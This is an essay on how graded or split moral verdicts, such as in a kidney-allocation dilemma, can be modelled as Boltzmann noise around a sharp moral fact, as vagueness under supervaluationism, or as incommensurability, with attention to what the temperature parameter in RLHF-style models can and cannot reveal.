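# Graded moral verdicts: noisy access to a sharp fact, vagueness or incommensurability

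## Split verdicts and the temperature in a noise model

A moral verdict is graded when it is not all-or-nothing, as when people hesitate over a question, answer it differently on different days, or split almost evenly. Suppose two patients need a kidney and only one is available. Patient A is underweight, supports one elderly relative, has waited five years and would gain ten years of life from a transplant. Patient B is obese, has no dependents, has waited three years and would gain twenty. After the operation, A could work 20 hours a week and B 40. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked 52 people over as many as ten sessions which of these patients should get the kidney, and 52.9% of the answers favoured A.

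Statisticians and AI researchers usually explain such numbers by treating each verdict as a reading of a definite quantity plus random error. A single parameter, the temperature, measures the size of the error. Philosophers have other explanations, and what we can learn from the verdicts depends on which one is right.

"Graded" can mean three things, and the kidney pair shows all of them. One person's answers can vary when the question is repeated. Participants gave their own more frequent answer 86.4% of the time on average, so about one answer in seven went the other way. A population can also split, here 53 to 47. And a person can voice hesitation or partial confidence. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about nearly the same pair. One called it "a really difficult one" and chose B for the extra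 years of life. Another chose A and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

A group can split evenly even if none of its members ever wavers, and a person can give the same answer twenty times while doubting it each time. If every participant in the kidney study had had the same 52.9% chance of answering A on each occasion, they would have matched their own usual answer only about 60% of the time, well below the observed 86%. The split therefore comes more from steady differences between people than from individual wavering. A noise model can use the same formula to fit either kind of variation, or a stated confidence of 73%, so the formula alone doesn't show which one it was fitted to.

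### The Boltzmann rule

The most common noise model in machine learning is the Boltzmann rule, which takes its name from a distribution in statistical mechanics. For two options it reads:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(A) − V(B)) / T))

P(A over B) is the chance that a verdict favours A. V(A) and V(B) are the values of the two options, each a single number, and exp is the exponential function. T is the temperature, a positive number that sets how random the verdicts are. Many papers write β for 1/T and call it the rationality parameter. With more than two options, the chance that a verdict favours a particular option is proportional to exp(V/T), where V is that option's value.

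Suppose A is better by one unit. The rule gives A 73% of the verdicts at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. A's share approaches 100% as T falls towards zero, and 50% as T grows without limit. Two options of equal value get 50% each at any temperature. An even split can therefore mean that the options are equal, or that noise has hidden a real difference between them.

The same rule can also be described as adding a random error, the "noise", to the true difference V(A) − V(B) and giving the verdict to A whenever the total is above zero. The error is drawn from a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution, and its spread is proportional to T.

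### Why researchers use it, and what it leaves out

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, review the usual justifications for this rule. The simplest is convenience, because varying one parameter takes the model from random choice to perfect choice. The rule also satisfies the psychologist Duncan Luce's axiom that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on which other options are available.

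*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a more principled argument. Suppose an observer knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some average amount ε. Many probability distributions fit that description, and the observer picks the one with the greatest entropy because it assumes the least beyond the known fact. Under this distribution, the probability of each choice is proportional to exp(βV), where β is the multiplier on the average-shortfall constraint. A larger shortfall goes with a smaller β and so a higher temperature. For instance, if two options differ in value by one unit, an average shortfall of 0.27 means the person picks the worse one 27% of the time, which matches the rule at T = 1.

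The Boltzmann rule can also be derived from the effort that thinking takes. A person starts with a random pick and has to spend effort to find out which option is better. If the effort for each unit of information is equivalent to losing T units of value, the policy that best balances expected value against effort is the Boltzmann rule with temperature T. Someone who needs little effort to think therefore has a low temperature and lands close to the best option.

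Both derivations assume V, so neither can show that moral options have values of this kind. A shortfall from the best option and the effort of finding that option make sense only if some option is best or tied for best.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that the rule is useful but set out its limits. Noise models with differently shaped errors are just as plausible. More seriously, people make mistakes in predictable directions. They respond to a question's framing, anchor on the first number they hear, and weigh losses more heavily than gains. Errors that were equally likely in either direction would not produce that pattern.

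A further objection is that V assigns every option a single number, which implies that of any two options, either one is better or they are equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security and no political freedom. That person may prefer neither option and yet not regard them as equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences out of reasons, using concepts such as honesty or helpfulness. A number alone leaves out the reasons an option won, which include much of what one would need to predict the verdict on a new case.

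### What the verdicts fix and what they leave open

Rearranging the rule shows what a verdict rate can reveal:

(V(A) − V(B)) / T = ln(P / (1 − P))

The right-hand side comes from the data, which determine only the ratio on the left-hand side. A rate of 73% makes that ratio equal to 1, which fits a value difference of 1 with T = 1 and a difference of 0.1 with T = 0.1 equally well. The table gives the share of verdicts for A under different combinations of value difference and T.

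| Value difference | T = 0.1 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 52.5% | 50.2% |
| 1 | over 99.99% | 73% | 52.5% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 73% |

So a rate of 73% could come from a careful judge facing a close call or from an erratic judge facing an easy one.

Verdicts on more pairs test the rule but do not remove the difficulty. If 73% favour A over B and 73% favour B over C, the rule predicts that 88% will favour A over C, so an observed figure of 60% would count against it. But even when the predictions succeed, multiplying every value and the temperature by ten leaves them unchanged. The direction of the values is also an assumption. If we reverse the sign of every value and make T negative, the same verdicts fit a person who aims at the worse option and usually chooses it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for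 simpler models does not rule out such hypotheses.

One of the earliest noise models for moral verdicts used this freedom to define its scale. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Thurstone gave 266 Chicago students all 171 pairings of nineteen offences and asked which offence in each pair was more serious. He used the normal curve instead of the logistic one. He had no independent measure of seriousness, so he took the spread of the error as his unit. The noise therefore has size one by definition, and there is no further fact about how large it really is. Boerstler and colleagues also set the scale by convention. They fit a weight for each feature of the patients, then rescale each person's weights to the same overall length.

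To determine T, a researcher needs outside information about V. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the usual method, a calibration set of options whose values the researcher already knows, and notes that the standard model sets β to 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating β particularly harms a system's inferences. The setting can matter even if only the ratio counts, because a system that already has a scale of values, or that combines several kinds of feedback, needs relative temperatures to decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence.

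Comparing temperatures also requires an assumption. If a hurried judge favours A 62% of the time and an unhurried one 73%, the hurried judge's temperature is twice as high, provided that the value difference is the same for both. We can safely assume this for two thermometers in one bath, but for two people judging the kidney pair, it amounts to assuming that they are measuring the same thing.

Everything else that people say about T is therefore an interpretation. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes the common interpretation in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. Developers treat β as a constant that represents how reliable the annotators are. Horter and colleagues instead lower β for any comparison that a second model flags as probably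 biased.

Their test problems have right answers. In one famous case, people read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student, and most judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so they are mistaken, and it is fair to say they lack "reliability". For the kidney pair, there is no comparable proof that either answer is right. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found that people changed 6–20% of their answers to repeated kidney pairs, but the choices alone could not show whether a given person had tired or reconsidered.

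### From choices to verdicts

Much of the case for the Boltzmann rule concerns choices, where it is natural to talk of error. If a customer picks tea over coffee 73% of the time, V can stand for how much that customer likes each drink, and T for how erratically they order given those preferences. Both are facts about the customer. Another customer who mostly picks coffee has different values of V, and neither is wrong.

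A moral verdict is about what ought to happen rather than what the chooser likes. Someone who judges that patient A should get the kidney contradicts someone who judges that patient B should get it, and either claim may be correct, incorrect or neither. Calling the minority's verdicts errors presupposes that there is a fact they get wrong, and the chooser's own likings can no longer supply that fact.

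The literature often conflates verdicts with choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose, a liking, or an all-things-considered judgment. Jeon and colleagues model even an instruction such as "Do not go over the water" as a choice among things the person might have said. Boerstler and colleagues deliberately asked who *should* get the kidney, rather than whom the participant would give it to. But in the study with this pair, each answer opened a window warning the participant, "You are about to give the kidney to Patient A" (or B), which makes the verdict feel much like a choice.

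One can apply the rule to moral judgments without positing any moral fact. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, use it for both decisions and judgments, and they build V from the weight a person puts on kin, group members, strangers and so on. In their model, an error is a departure from the person's own moral theory, whether or not that theory is true.

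Thurstone measured seriousness "as judged" and allowed that the whole group might be quite wrong by some objective standard. His reasoning began with a single judge whose impressions fluctuate around an average, but his data came from 266 different students. He called the step from one judge to many "a weak point in the argument", because it assumes that each offence has one mean seriousness for everyone. Even if that assumption holds, a judge who misses the group's average has not necessarily missed the moral truth.

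The stronger assumption is familiar from the theory of voting. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, contrast two views of voting. On the first, votes express personal preferences, and the purpose of an election is to find a compromise between them. On the second, some candidates are better independently of anyone's preferences, and an election is a way to find the truth from votes that are noisy estimates of it. The second view goes back to the eighteenth century, when Condorcet assumed that each voter ranks two candidates correctly with some probability above one half.

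Treating votes as evidence rather than as a compromise makes a large difference even when the result is narrow. Suppose 100 people vote 53 to 47 for A. As a compromise, that is a slim majority. But if each voter is independently right 60% of the time, the same count favours "A is correct" over "B is correct" by 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1.

That 11 to 1 figure holds only if one answer is correct, and a successful fit doesn't establish that one is. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that any voting rule can be interpreted as an estimate of a correct outcome if the votes need not be independent of one another. AI research usually leaves the assumption of a correct answer unstated. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), methods that learn from human feedback treat conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a common ground truth.

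T has three main readings for the kidney pair. If there is a sharp moral fact, meaning a definite truth about who should get the kidney whether or not anyone can know it, verdicts vary because people see it imperfectly, and T measures how imperfectly. If the moral term is vague and the pair is a borderline case, the term's meaning allows more than one boundary, and T reflects how people's verdicts spread over those boundaries. The options may instead be incommensurable, so that neither is better and they are not equally good, or on a par, which the philosopher Ruth Chang proposes as a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In either case, T reflects how people settle a matter that the reasons leave open.

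## The view that there is a sharp moral fact seen imperfectly

On this view, either one patient has the stronger claim to the kidney or the two claims are exactly equal, even if people hesitate to say which. The philosopher Timothy Williamson is the best-known defender of the idea that questions can have definite answers that are hidden from us. According to Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), Williamson also holds in his 2025 book that talk about what we ought to do often expresses truths independent of our minds, and that we know many of them.

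### Every comparison has an answer

In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) defend the first part of this view by looking at how "better" works. If one career is good and another is not, the good one is better. Few would dispute that inference, but it counts against the idea that some careers are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

Suppose a career as a clarinettist is incomparable with a career as a lawyer, and remains so if the clarinettist earns $10 less. If the clarinettist's salary keeps falling by $10, there will be a point where one clarinet career is good and the next, paying $10 less, is not. Any law career that is good is better than the lower-paid clarinet career, and any law career that is not good is worse than the higher-paid one. So no law career is incomparable with both, although a $10 difference doesn't rule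 this out elsewhere on the scale. The same exception would arise at the boundaries of "very good" and "extremely good". Dorr and colleagues think it more plausible that incomparability never occurs. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reply to this argument and maintain that incomparability can occur.

People say that neither of two options is better and that they aren't equal either. Dorr and colleagues compare this to saying that George Costanza is not bald but also not *not* bald. Taken literally, the remark about George is a contradiction, though we are tempted to say such things about borderline cases. They suggest that the remark about the two options is likewise a sign that the comparison is vague.

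The claim that A is better, B is better, or they are equal does not imply a sharp moral fact. It could be true even if nothing settled which of the three holds, as some theorists of vagueness say. A definite answer in every case requires a further doctrine.

### A boundary that nobody can find

Epistemicism is the view that vague terms have sharp boundaries which we cannot locate. On this view, a single hair separates the bald from the not bald. Williamson (1997), in *Précis of "Vagueness"*, holds that even a borderline statement is either true or false, although nobody can find out which.

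Part of the case for this view is logical. Suppose that neither "this patch is red" nor "this patch is not red" is true. A sentence is true exactly when things are as it describes, so the patch is both not red and not *not* red, which is a contradiction. Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, answers that either description of a borderline patch may still be right, because the matter is left open and the patch has no third status that excludes both. Someone who accepts this answer need not accept the premise that neither sentence is true, so the argument does not commit them to epistemicism. Williamson also relies on the simplicity and past success of classical logic, which epistemicism leaves intact.

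Williamson argues that a sharp boundary could exist without our being able to find it, because knowledge needs a margin for error. Suppose a row of patches runs from red to orange, each barely distinguishable from the next. To know by looking that a patch is red, a person must be reliable about patches like it, so its neighbours must be red too. No one can know this way that the last red patch is red, because anyone who called it red would probably have called the next one red too, and been wrong.

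Suikkanen's *Anti-luminosity and anti-realism in metaethics* applies a version of this reasoning to moral properties. In the kidney pair, suppose that patient A stays the same and only the years of life that B would gain vary. B should get the kidney for a gain of forty years, but not for no gain at all. Suppose also that a careful judge could always know when B should get it. If the gain falls one day at a time, the judge's confidence hardly changes between steps, so the judge can know that B should get the kidney at one step only if B should also get it at the next. After 14,600 steps, this leads to the absurd result that B should get the kidney for no gain. So there must be some gain for which B should get the kidney but the judge could not know it.

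When we apply an ordinary margin for error, we compare the actual situation with similar ones in which the facts differ slightly. But if 21 years is the smallest gain that favours B over A, with everything else about the patients fixed, most philosophers would say that this moral boundary is the same in every possible situation. Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, notes that no ordinary margin can explain our ignorance of such a necessary truth. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, likewise objects that the argument for margins fails when the relevant quantity is the same in all the nearby cases.

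Williamson solves this by varying the words instead. If people had used "bald" a little differently, it would have stood for a slightly more demanding condition, which Williamson calls "bald*" in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*. A speaker who correctly says "Jack is bald" could then easily have said the same words about the same scalp and been wrong. Native speakers can't detect such a small shift in meaning, so they don't know that Jack is bald even if he is.

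This works less well if moral words refer to the same moral property however loosely we use them, as some moral realists believe, because the nearby meanings would then not exist. Miriam Schoenfield argues that epistemicism does not explain moral vagueness if a robust moral realism is true, while John Hawthorne defends moral epistemicism in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2022). Dorr mentions a possible repair, on which a belief counts as knowledge only if the process behind it could not easily have produced a false belief. A judge who says by gut feeling that 21 years is enough would also have said so of a day less. This repair does not require a shift in meaning, but it remains to be shown that every way of judging is this unreliable.

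Wright raises the same doubt with a row of garden canes. Nobody can tell by eye which is the last cane under six feet, but anyone with a tape measure can. Margins for error explain why we can't find a boundary by our usual means, but not why we couldn't find it by better ones. In ethics, the equivalent of the tape measure would be a correct moral theory. If the right theory were simply to maximise years of life gained, the boundary for patient B would lie at ten years, since A would gain ten, and anyone could work it out. Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, assume for most of their paper that Williamson is right about sharp cut-offs, but still find his explanation of our ignorance unsatisfactory. We therefore have better reason to think that we are ignorant of moral boundaries now than that we always will be.

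### Moral cycles as mistakes

The view that options have a sharp moral ranking is also challenged by evidence that our intuitions don't form one. The philosopher Larry Temkin argues that our intuitions commonly form cycles, in which A seems better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. If moral value had this structure, we could not represent it by assigning a single number V to each option.

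The economist Robin Hanson replies in *Intransitivity Is Invisible* by comparing moral perception to sightings of alien spaceships. If one in a million people looking at clouds thought they saw a spaceship, and one in a billion really did, at most one report in a thousand would be correct, and the reports wouldn't show that spaceships exist. Hanson thinks moral perception, if we have it at all, is about as poor a guide to rare events, because verdicts vary so much with culture, person, day and wording. Most of our comparisons fall into a consistent order, which suggests that moral truth mostly does too. When three verdicts form a cycle, the best explanation is that at least one is a mistake.

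Random error can produce cyclic verdicts even when the options have a consistent order. If A is better than B and B is better than C, and each verdict on a pair has an independent chance e of being wrong, the three verdicts form a cycle with probability e(1 − e). People in the kidney study departed from their own usual answers about 14% of the time, and at that error rate the verdicts would form a cycle 12% of the time. If one trio in a hundred were really cyclic, those trios would produce cyclic verdicts about 64% of the time, but only about one in twenty of all apparent cycles would be real.

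Hanson says that the rate of cycles we see is similar to what error predicts, but cites no measurements. The argument is also weaker for cycles that most people report, and go on reporting when asked again. Independent errors should cancel out when many people judge the same trio, leaving the majority verdicts in a consistent order, so a persistent majority cycle needs another explanation. It could be real or come from a shared mistake. Hanson allows that enough data could reveal a rare effect, but more data would help distinguish a real cycle only from independent errors, not from a shared mistake.

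### What more judges can remove

In the noise model, the imperfection is random error, which averages out across judges. Suppose one patient has the better claim and each judge independently has a 60% chance of seeing it. With three judges, the majority is right 65% of the time, and with eleven, 75%. With 101 judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time, because we expect about 61 correct answers, give or take five, and a majority needs only 51.

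Asking the same judge again helps only if the judge's errors vary from one occasion to the next. Participants in the kidney study mostly repeated their earlier answers, so a hundred more sessions with one of them would mainly reveal that person's settled view. If that view is mistaken, only other judges can correct it, and only if they err in different directions.

In a second case, the judges share a bias. On two thirds of questions, each judge is right 70% of the time. On the remaining third, misleading wording lowers each judge's accuracy to 40%. A single judge is still right 60% of the time overall. The majority of 101 judges is almost always right on the fair questions but right only about 2% of the time on the misleading ones, so its overall accuracy is about 67%. Adding another thousand judges does not help, because it only makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the misleading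 questions.

| Judges | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 67% |
| 1,001 | over 99.99% | 67% |

The temperature does not reflect this bias. With 60% accuracy, T is about two and a half times the true difference in value. When the wording lowers accuracy to 40%, the Boltzmann rule fits the verdicts just as well at the same temperature, but with the wrong patient rated higher. So even if there is a moral fact and people see it imperfectly, T measures only the unreliability that varies between judges or occasions, and the unreliability they share is absorbed into the estimate of V.

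### What more judges cannot remove

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry separates borderline cases that a better method could settle from those that no inquiry could. A mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index. Detectives once could not tell which of two identical twins had committed a murder, until they learned that twins have different fingerprints. But no investigation will find the boundary for "heap", the smallest number of grains that makes one. Epistemicists agree, but hold that such a number exists.

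On the earlier scale, where only B's gain varies, T has a real unit because the gain is measured in years. Suppose that verdicts divide evenly when B would gain 21 years and that 73% favour B at 25. If B's value rises steadily with the years gained, T is four years. Ten thousand independent verdicts near the midpoint would be enough to estimate it to within about two months.

None of this locates the boundary. The midpoint is the gain at which people divide evenly, but the least gain that makes B's claim stronger could be 18 years, or 24. An epistemicist can't simply equate the two, because a survey could then find the boundary and it would not be unknowable. So T measures at most how widely judgments scatter around the midpoint. Wide scatter suggests a wide margin for error, since judges who could easily have answered differently are not reliable. But judges can agree closely without having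 found the boundary. If a hospital committee told its members to favour B whenever the gain exceeds 21 years, T would drop to zero without anyone learning more about who deserves the kidney.

It is also misleading to call the judges in a borderline case unreliable. When someone gets a clear case wrong, we explain the mistake by something like fatigue, bad light or a misread question. Wright holds that two people can disagree about a borderline case without anything of that sort having gone wrong for either. He points out that an epistemicist can accept this and add only that one of them is still mistaken. The noise in that person's judgment would then be something that no examination of the person could find.

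Dorr, in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, doubts that hesitation over borderline cases is a sign of ignorance. We hesitate to say whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full", and whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy. In the galaxy case we lack information, but someone who knew everything relevant about the glass would still not want to say yes or no. The epistemicist has to reply that this person lacks one fact, the location of the boundary, and that the hesitation feels different because no one has any idea how to look for it. That reply is consistent, but it means the feeling of hesitation doesn't support epistemicism. So the person in the kidney interviews who called the choice "a really difficult one" may or may not have been missing a fact.

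### Would an exact cut-off be arbitrary?

The most natural objection to a sharp moral boundary is that nothing could explain why, for example, B should get the kidney for a gain of 21 years and three days but not for a day less.

Forrester (2022), in *Epistemicism and Commensurability*, argues that this complaint also applies to the alternatives. He holds that any two goods are comparable, and that some pairs seem not to be only because of our ignorance. His first argument is that the alternatives need more unexplained structure. As B's gain rises, the epistemicist needs one transition, where B's claim goes from weaker to stronger. A theory with a middle zone of incommensurable cases needs two, one where B's claim stops being weaker and another where it becomes stronger, and so does Chang's theory of parity. Two exact transitions look at least as arbitrary as one. A defender of the zone could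 say that its edges are vague, but would then need both incommensurability and vagueness, when vagueness alone might explain the whole zone.

Forrester's argument depends on the two transitions being unexplained, since he grants that two would be no worse than one if something explained them. He also exempts Flanigan and Halstead's theory from the argument, because they treat the edges of the zone as indeterminate in the same way as its middle. Even if the argument succeeds, the sharp view still has an arbitrary boundary.

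The remaining boundary looks less arbitrary if values are quantities in their own right. When we add sand to one pan of a balance, the two weights determine which grain tips it, and nothing else about that grain needs to be special. A boundary at 21 years and three days would likewise follow from the values of the two outcomes. But this assumes that the outcomes have exact values, which was already the noise model's starting assumption.

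Forrester's second argument is that only ignorance explains which comparisons seem to lack an answer. A theorist of vagueness might say that our use of "better" settles which comparisons these are, as our use of "bald" settles who is borderline bald. Forrester objects that a change in how people speak could then make one career better than another when the two had been incommensurable. The obvious reply is that a change in usage would alter what the sentence "this career is better" means without changing the careers, just as shifting from "bald" to "bald*" doesn't change how much hair Jack has.

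Some apparent counterexamples don't seem to involve ignorance. Someone choosing between a cup of tea and a cup of coffee seems to know everything relevant, yet may still judge that neither is better and that they are not equal. Forrester replies that we know less than we think, even about ourselves, because we remember past experiences imperfectly and are bad at predicting how a choice will affect our welfare. That may be right about drinks, but this is ordinary ignorance, which better memory or prediction would reduce. It doesn't show that there is still an answer once we have all such information.

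Wright's deepest objection is that epistemicists don't say what in our habits or intentions could make a word like "tall" begin to apply at one precise fraction of an inch. He calls this silence "semantic mysticism". A realist can answer that moral facts fix the boundaries of moral words, whatever our habits, though no such answer is available for "tall". But if moral words would have kept the same meaning under slightly different habits, Williamson's appeal to shifts in meaning no longer explains why we can't find those boundaries. The realist would have to say instead that our ways of judging are unreliable, and a better way of judging might then reveal the boundaries.

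## The view that moral terms have borderline cases

On the view that moral terms have borderline cases, "wrong" is vague in much the way that "tall" is. Some acts are clearly wrong, some are clearly not, and others fall in between, where people can hesitate without having missed anything. Wright's complaint that nothing in our habits could give a word an exact boundary doesn't count against this view, because its defenders deny that there is one.

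Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, gives the example of amputating one person's arm to save other people's lives. This is impermissible if it saves one life and permissible if it saves a billion. In a series of amputations that each save one more life than the last, no step looks like the point where amputation becomes permissible.

Philosophers call this a sorites series, from the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* entry describes the ancient puzzle behind the name. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap. So two grains are not a heap, nor are three, and repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a million grains are not a heap either. In the moral version, amputating to save one life is wrong, and one extra life never makes a wrong amputation permissible,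 so amputating to save a billion lives is wrong too.

Such series are easy to find. Dougherty (2013) observes in *Vague Value* that you may save a friend at the expense of a few strangers but not of very many. No number of strangers seems to be the exact limit. In *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, Dougherty also describes a human zygote that grows into a child in an incubator. At some stage we give it a higher moral status than a cat, but it is hard to believe that it gains this status in a particular millisecond.

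Some moral theories leave no room for borderline cases. Schoenfield mentions a theory that always requires us to produce the most pleasure, which has no borderline cases if amounts of pleasure are exact. Another example is a theory that ranks acts as better or worse without using on/off words like "permissible". The noise model resembles this ranking theory because V places every option on an exact scale.

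But "better" may be vague too. Schoenfield thinks the amputation series also produces borderline cases of "all things considered better". In an encyclopedia entry on vagueness, Égré (2026) notes that words like "good" and "intelligent" leave open which qualities matter and how to combine them. Similarly, whether patient A in the kidney pair has the better claim depends on how we weigh A's longer wait and elderly relative against B's ten additional years of life, and our concept of a better claim may not fix the weights. The philosopher John Broome goes further and argues that seemingly incommensurable options are really borderline cases of "better".

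### Truth on every admissible threshold

Supervaluationism, which Kit Fine developed in 1975, is the standard way to make sense of borderline cases without hidden boundaries. Our use of "permissible" rules out some thresholds. For example, nobody who understands the word could put the threshold for amputation at a billion lives. But many thresholds are compatible with everything we mean by the word, and these are called admissible. A claim is determinately true if it holds on every admissible threshold, determinately false if it holds on none, and indeterminate if it holds on only some.

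Suppose the admissible thresholds run from 3 lives to 300. Then amputating an arm to save two people is determinately impermissible, and amputating one to save a thousand is determinately permissible. It is indeterminate whether amputating one to save fifty is permissible.

On this view, "Amputating to save fifty people is either permissible or not" is determinately true because it holds on every threshold, although neither half is determinately true. Likewise, it is determinately true that *some* number of lives is the smallest that makes amputation permissible, even though no particular number is determinately the smallest. The sorites argument fails because its second premise, that one extra life never makes a difference, is false on every threshold.

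Unlike epistemicists, supervaluationists deny that there is a particular number left to discover. Two competent speakers who disagree about amputating for fifty lives may therefore both know all the relevant facts.

### The same curve without error

Admissible thresholds can produce exactly the curve that a noise model attributes to error. Suppose that acts vary in harm on a scale from 0 to 100, and that an act is wrong if its harm h reaches the threshold. Let the admissible thresholds follow a logistic distribution, as errors do under the Boltzmann rule, with centre c and spread s. An act of harm h is wrong on all the thresholds at or below h, and their share of the total is:

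share of thresholds = 1 / (1 + exp(−(h − c) / s))

With c = 50 and s = 5, an act of harm 50 is wrong on 50% of the admissible thresholds, an act of harm 55 on 73%, and an act of harm 60 on 88%. These percentages follow the Boltzmann rule, with h − c in place of the value difference and s in place of T. But the derivation does not assume that anyone makes errors, and there is no true boundary to miss. The parameter s measures the width of the borderline region, and when s is 5, nine tenths of the thresholds lie between about 35 and 65.

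Researchers who model vague language already use one curve to represent either uncertainty about a precise threshold or variation in where the threshold lies. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025), which covers expressions such as "recently", notes that probability can represent either one, though it describes epistemicism and supervaluationism as fundamentally different. The same 73% can therefore stand for any of three quantities.

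| Reading | What the 73% is | What the spread measures |
|---|---|---|
| Noise model | Chance that a fallible judge calls the act wrong | Size of the judges' errors |
| Epistemicism | Probability that the hidden boundary lies at or below the act | Uncertainty about the boundary |
| Supervaluationism | Share of admissible thresholds on which the act is wrong | Width of the borderline region |

These readings differ on what would reduce the spread. If the spread comes from error, then rest, time and practice should reduce it. If it is the width of a borderline region, even perfect judges would show the same spread, and it would shrink only if the word acquired a more exact meaning.

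The derivation also assumes more than supervaluationism provides. For one thing, a logistic curve has no ends, so a few thresholds lie above any act, however harmful, and no act would be determinately wrong. We can fix this by cutting off the curve at, say, 30 and 70. The share for an act of harm 55 then rises only from 73% to 74%, and any act of harm 70 or more is determinately wrong.

A more serious problem is that supervaluationism provides no way to weight the admissible thresholds. In the amputation case, the thresholds run from 3 to 300 lives. If every whole number in that range counts equally, amputating to save fifty people is permissible on 16% of them. If we instead give equal weight to equal ratios, so that the range from 3 to 30 counts as much as the range from 30 to 300, the figure is 61%. The meaning of "permissible" doesn't determine which weighting is correct. The case is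 indeterminate on both weightings, which is all the theory requires, but the exact percentage depends on which one the modeller chooses.

### From thresholds to verdicts

Even with the weights settled, 73% is only a share of thresholds. To treat it as a share of verdicts, we must also assume that each time someone judges an act, they in effect draw a threshold at random from the distribution of admissible thresholds and answer accordingly.

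Supervaluationism is a theory of when sentences are true, so it does not supply this assumption. It leaves open how people answer when they must say yes or no about a sentence that is neither determinately true nor determinately false. They might cautiously call an act wrong only if it is determinately wrong. With thresholds between 30 and 70, everyone would then switch from "not wrong" to "wrong" at a harm of 70. Fitting a noise model to their verdicts would give a temperature of zero, even though the borderline region is forty points wide.

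People can also use inadmissible thresholds. If Schoenfield is right that the case is clear, someone who sees nothing wrong with amputating an arm to save one life is mistaken. A survey would count this verdict along with the others and so overstate the width of the borderline region.

Some evidence suggests that verdicts vary as the assumption predicts. Égré's entry cites a 1978 study by McCloskey and Glucksberg on everyday categories. People agree that a car is a vehicle but disagree about whether an elevator is one, and the same person may answer differently on different occasions. Sampling would explain both kinds of variation, but so would imperfect knowledge of a hidden boundary.

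It is also unclear why speakers would sample. *Explaining vague language* (Égré and Spector, 2024) discusses a result by the economist Barton Lipman, who modelled vagueness as a mixed strategy, meaning that a speaker chooses words partly at random. In his model, vague language is never strictly more useful than precise language at equilibrium. Égré, Spector and two colleagues have argued that vague words can nevertheless be more informative. Someone who isn't sure how many people came to a party can say "around 70" to convey that numbers near 70 are more likely than numbers far from it. This gives speakers a good reason to use vague words, but not to choose at random between "wrong" and "not wrong".

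### Borel's curve and two sources of spread

The mathematician Émile Borel connected vagueness with the theory of errors in 1907. In an essay on the heap, he rejected as ridiculous the idea that 2,342 grains of wheat might fall short of a heap while 2,343 make one. Égré reports that Borel thought questions about whether "heap" applies are "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer". Borel replaced the sudden step from "no" to "yes" with a smooth curve for the probability that people apply the word.

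The curve came from the Gaussian law of measurement errors, which astronomers used to describe how repeated observations of a star scatter around its true position. Barberousse and Égré (2014) explain in *Borel on the Heap* that Borel used statistical fluctuation to undermine the notion of a sharp boundary. In what may be the first statistical account of vagueness, he thus used the mathematics that the noise model applies to errors about a fact as part of a case against there being such a fact.

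But a smooth curve of usage doesn't rule out a sharp boundary. Benovsky examines a view called statistical epistemicism, on which our varied use of a vague word gives it a precise meaning that we don't know. If a word applied wherever most speakers would apply it, for instance, the boundary would lie where Borel's curve crosses 50%. Barberousse and Égré themselves regard the link between Borel's statistical imprecision and indeterminacy of meaning as problematic.

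Égré thinks vague words are best described by combining ignorance with open meaning. If we judge that Safia is tall, we may be unsure about both her height and the threshold for "tall". Verdicts can vary because we misperceive her height or because the threshold shifts.

His entry illustrates the shifting threshold with a normal distribution that has a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. If we know that someone is exactly 185 cm tall, the chance that their height exceeds the threshold is 84%. If we instead judge height by eye, with an independent normal error that has a standard deviation of 12 cm, the variances add. The total standard deviation is then √(5² + 12²) = 13 cm, and the chance of the verdict "tall" falls to 65%. Someone who saw only the verdicts could work out the total but not how much came from each source, because a threshold spread of 12 cm and a perceptual error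 of 5 cm would fit equally well.

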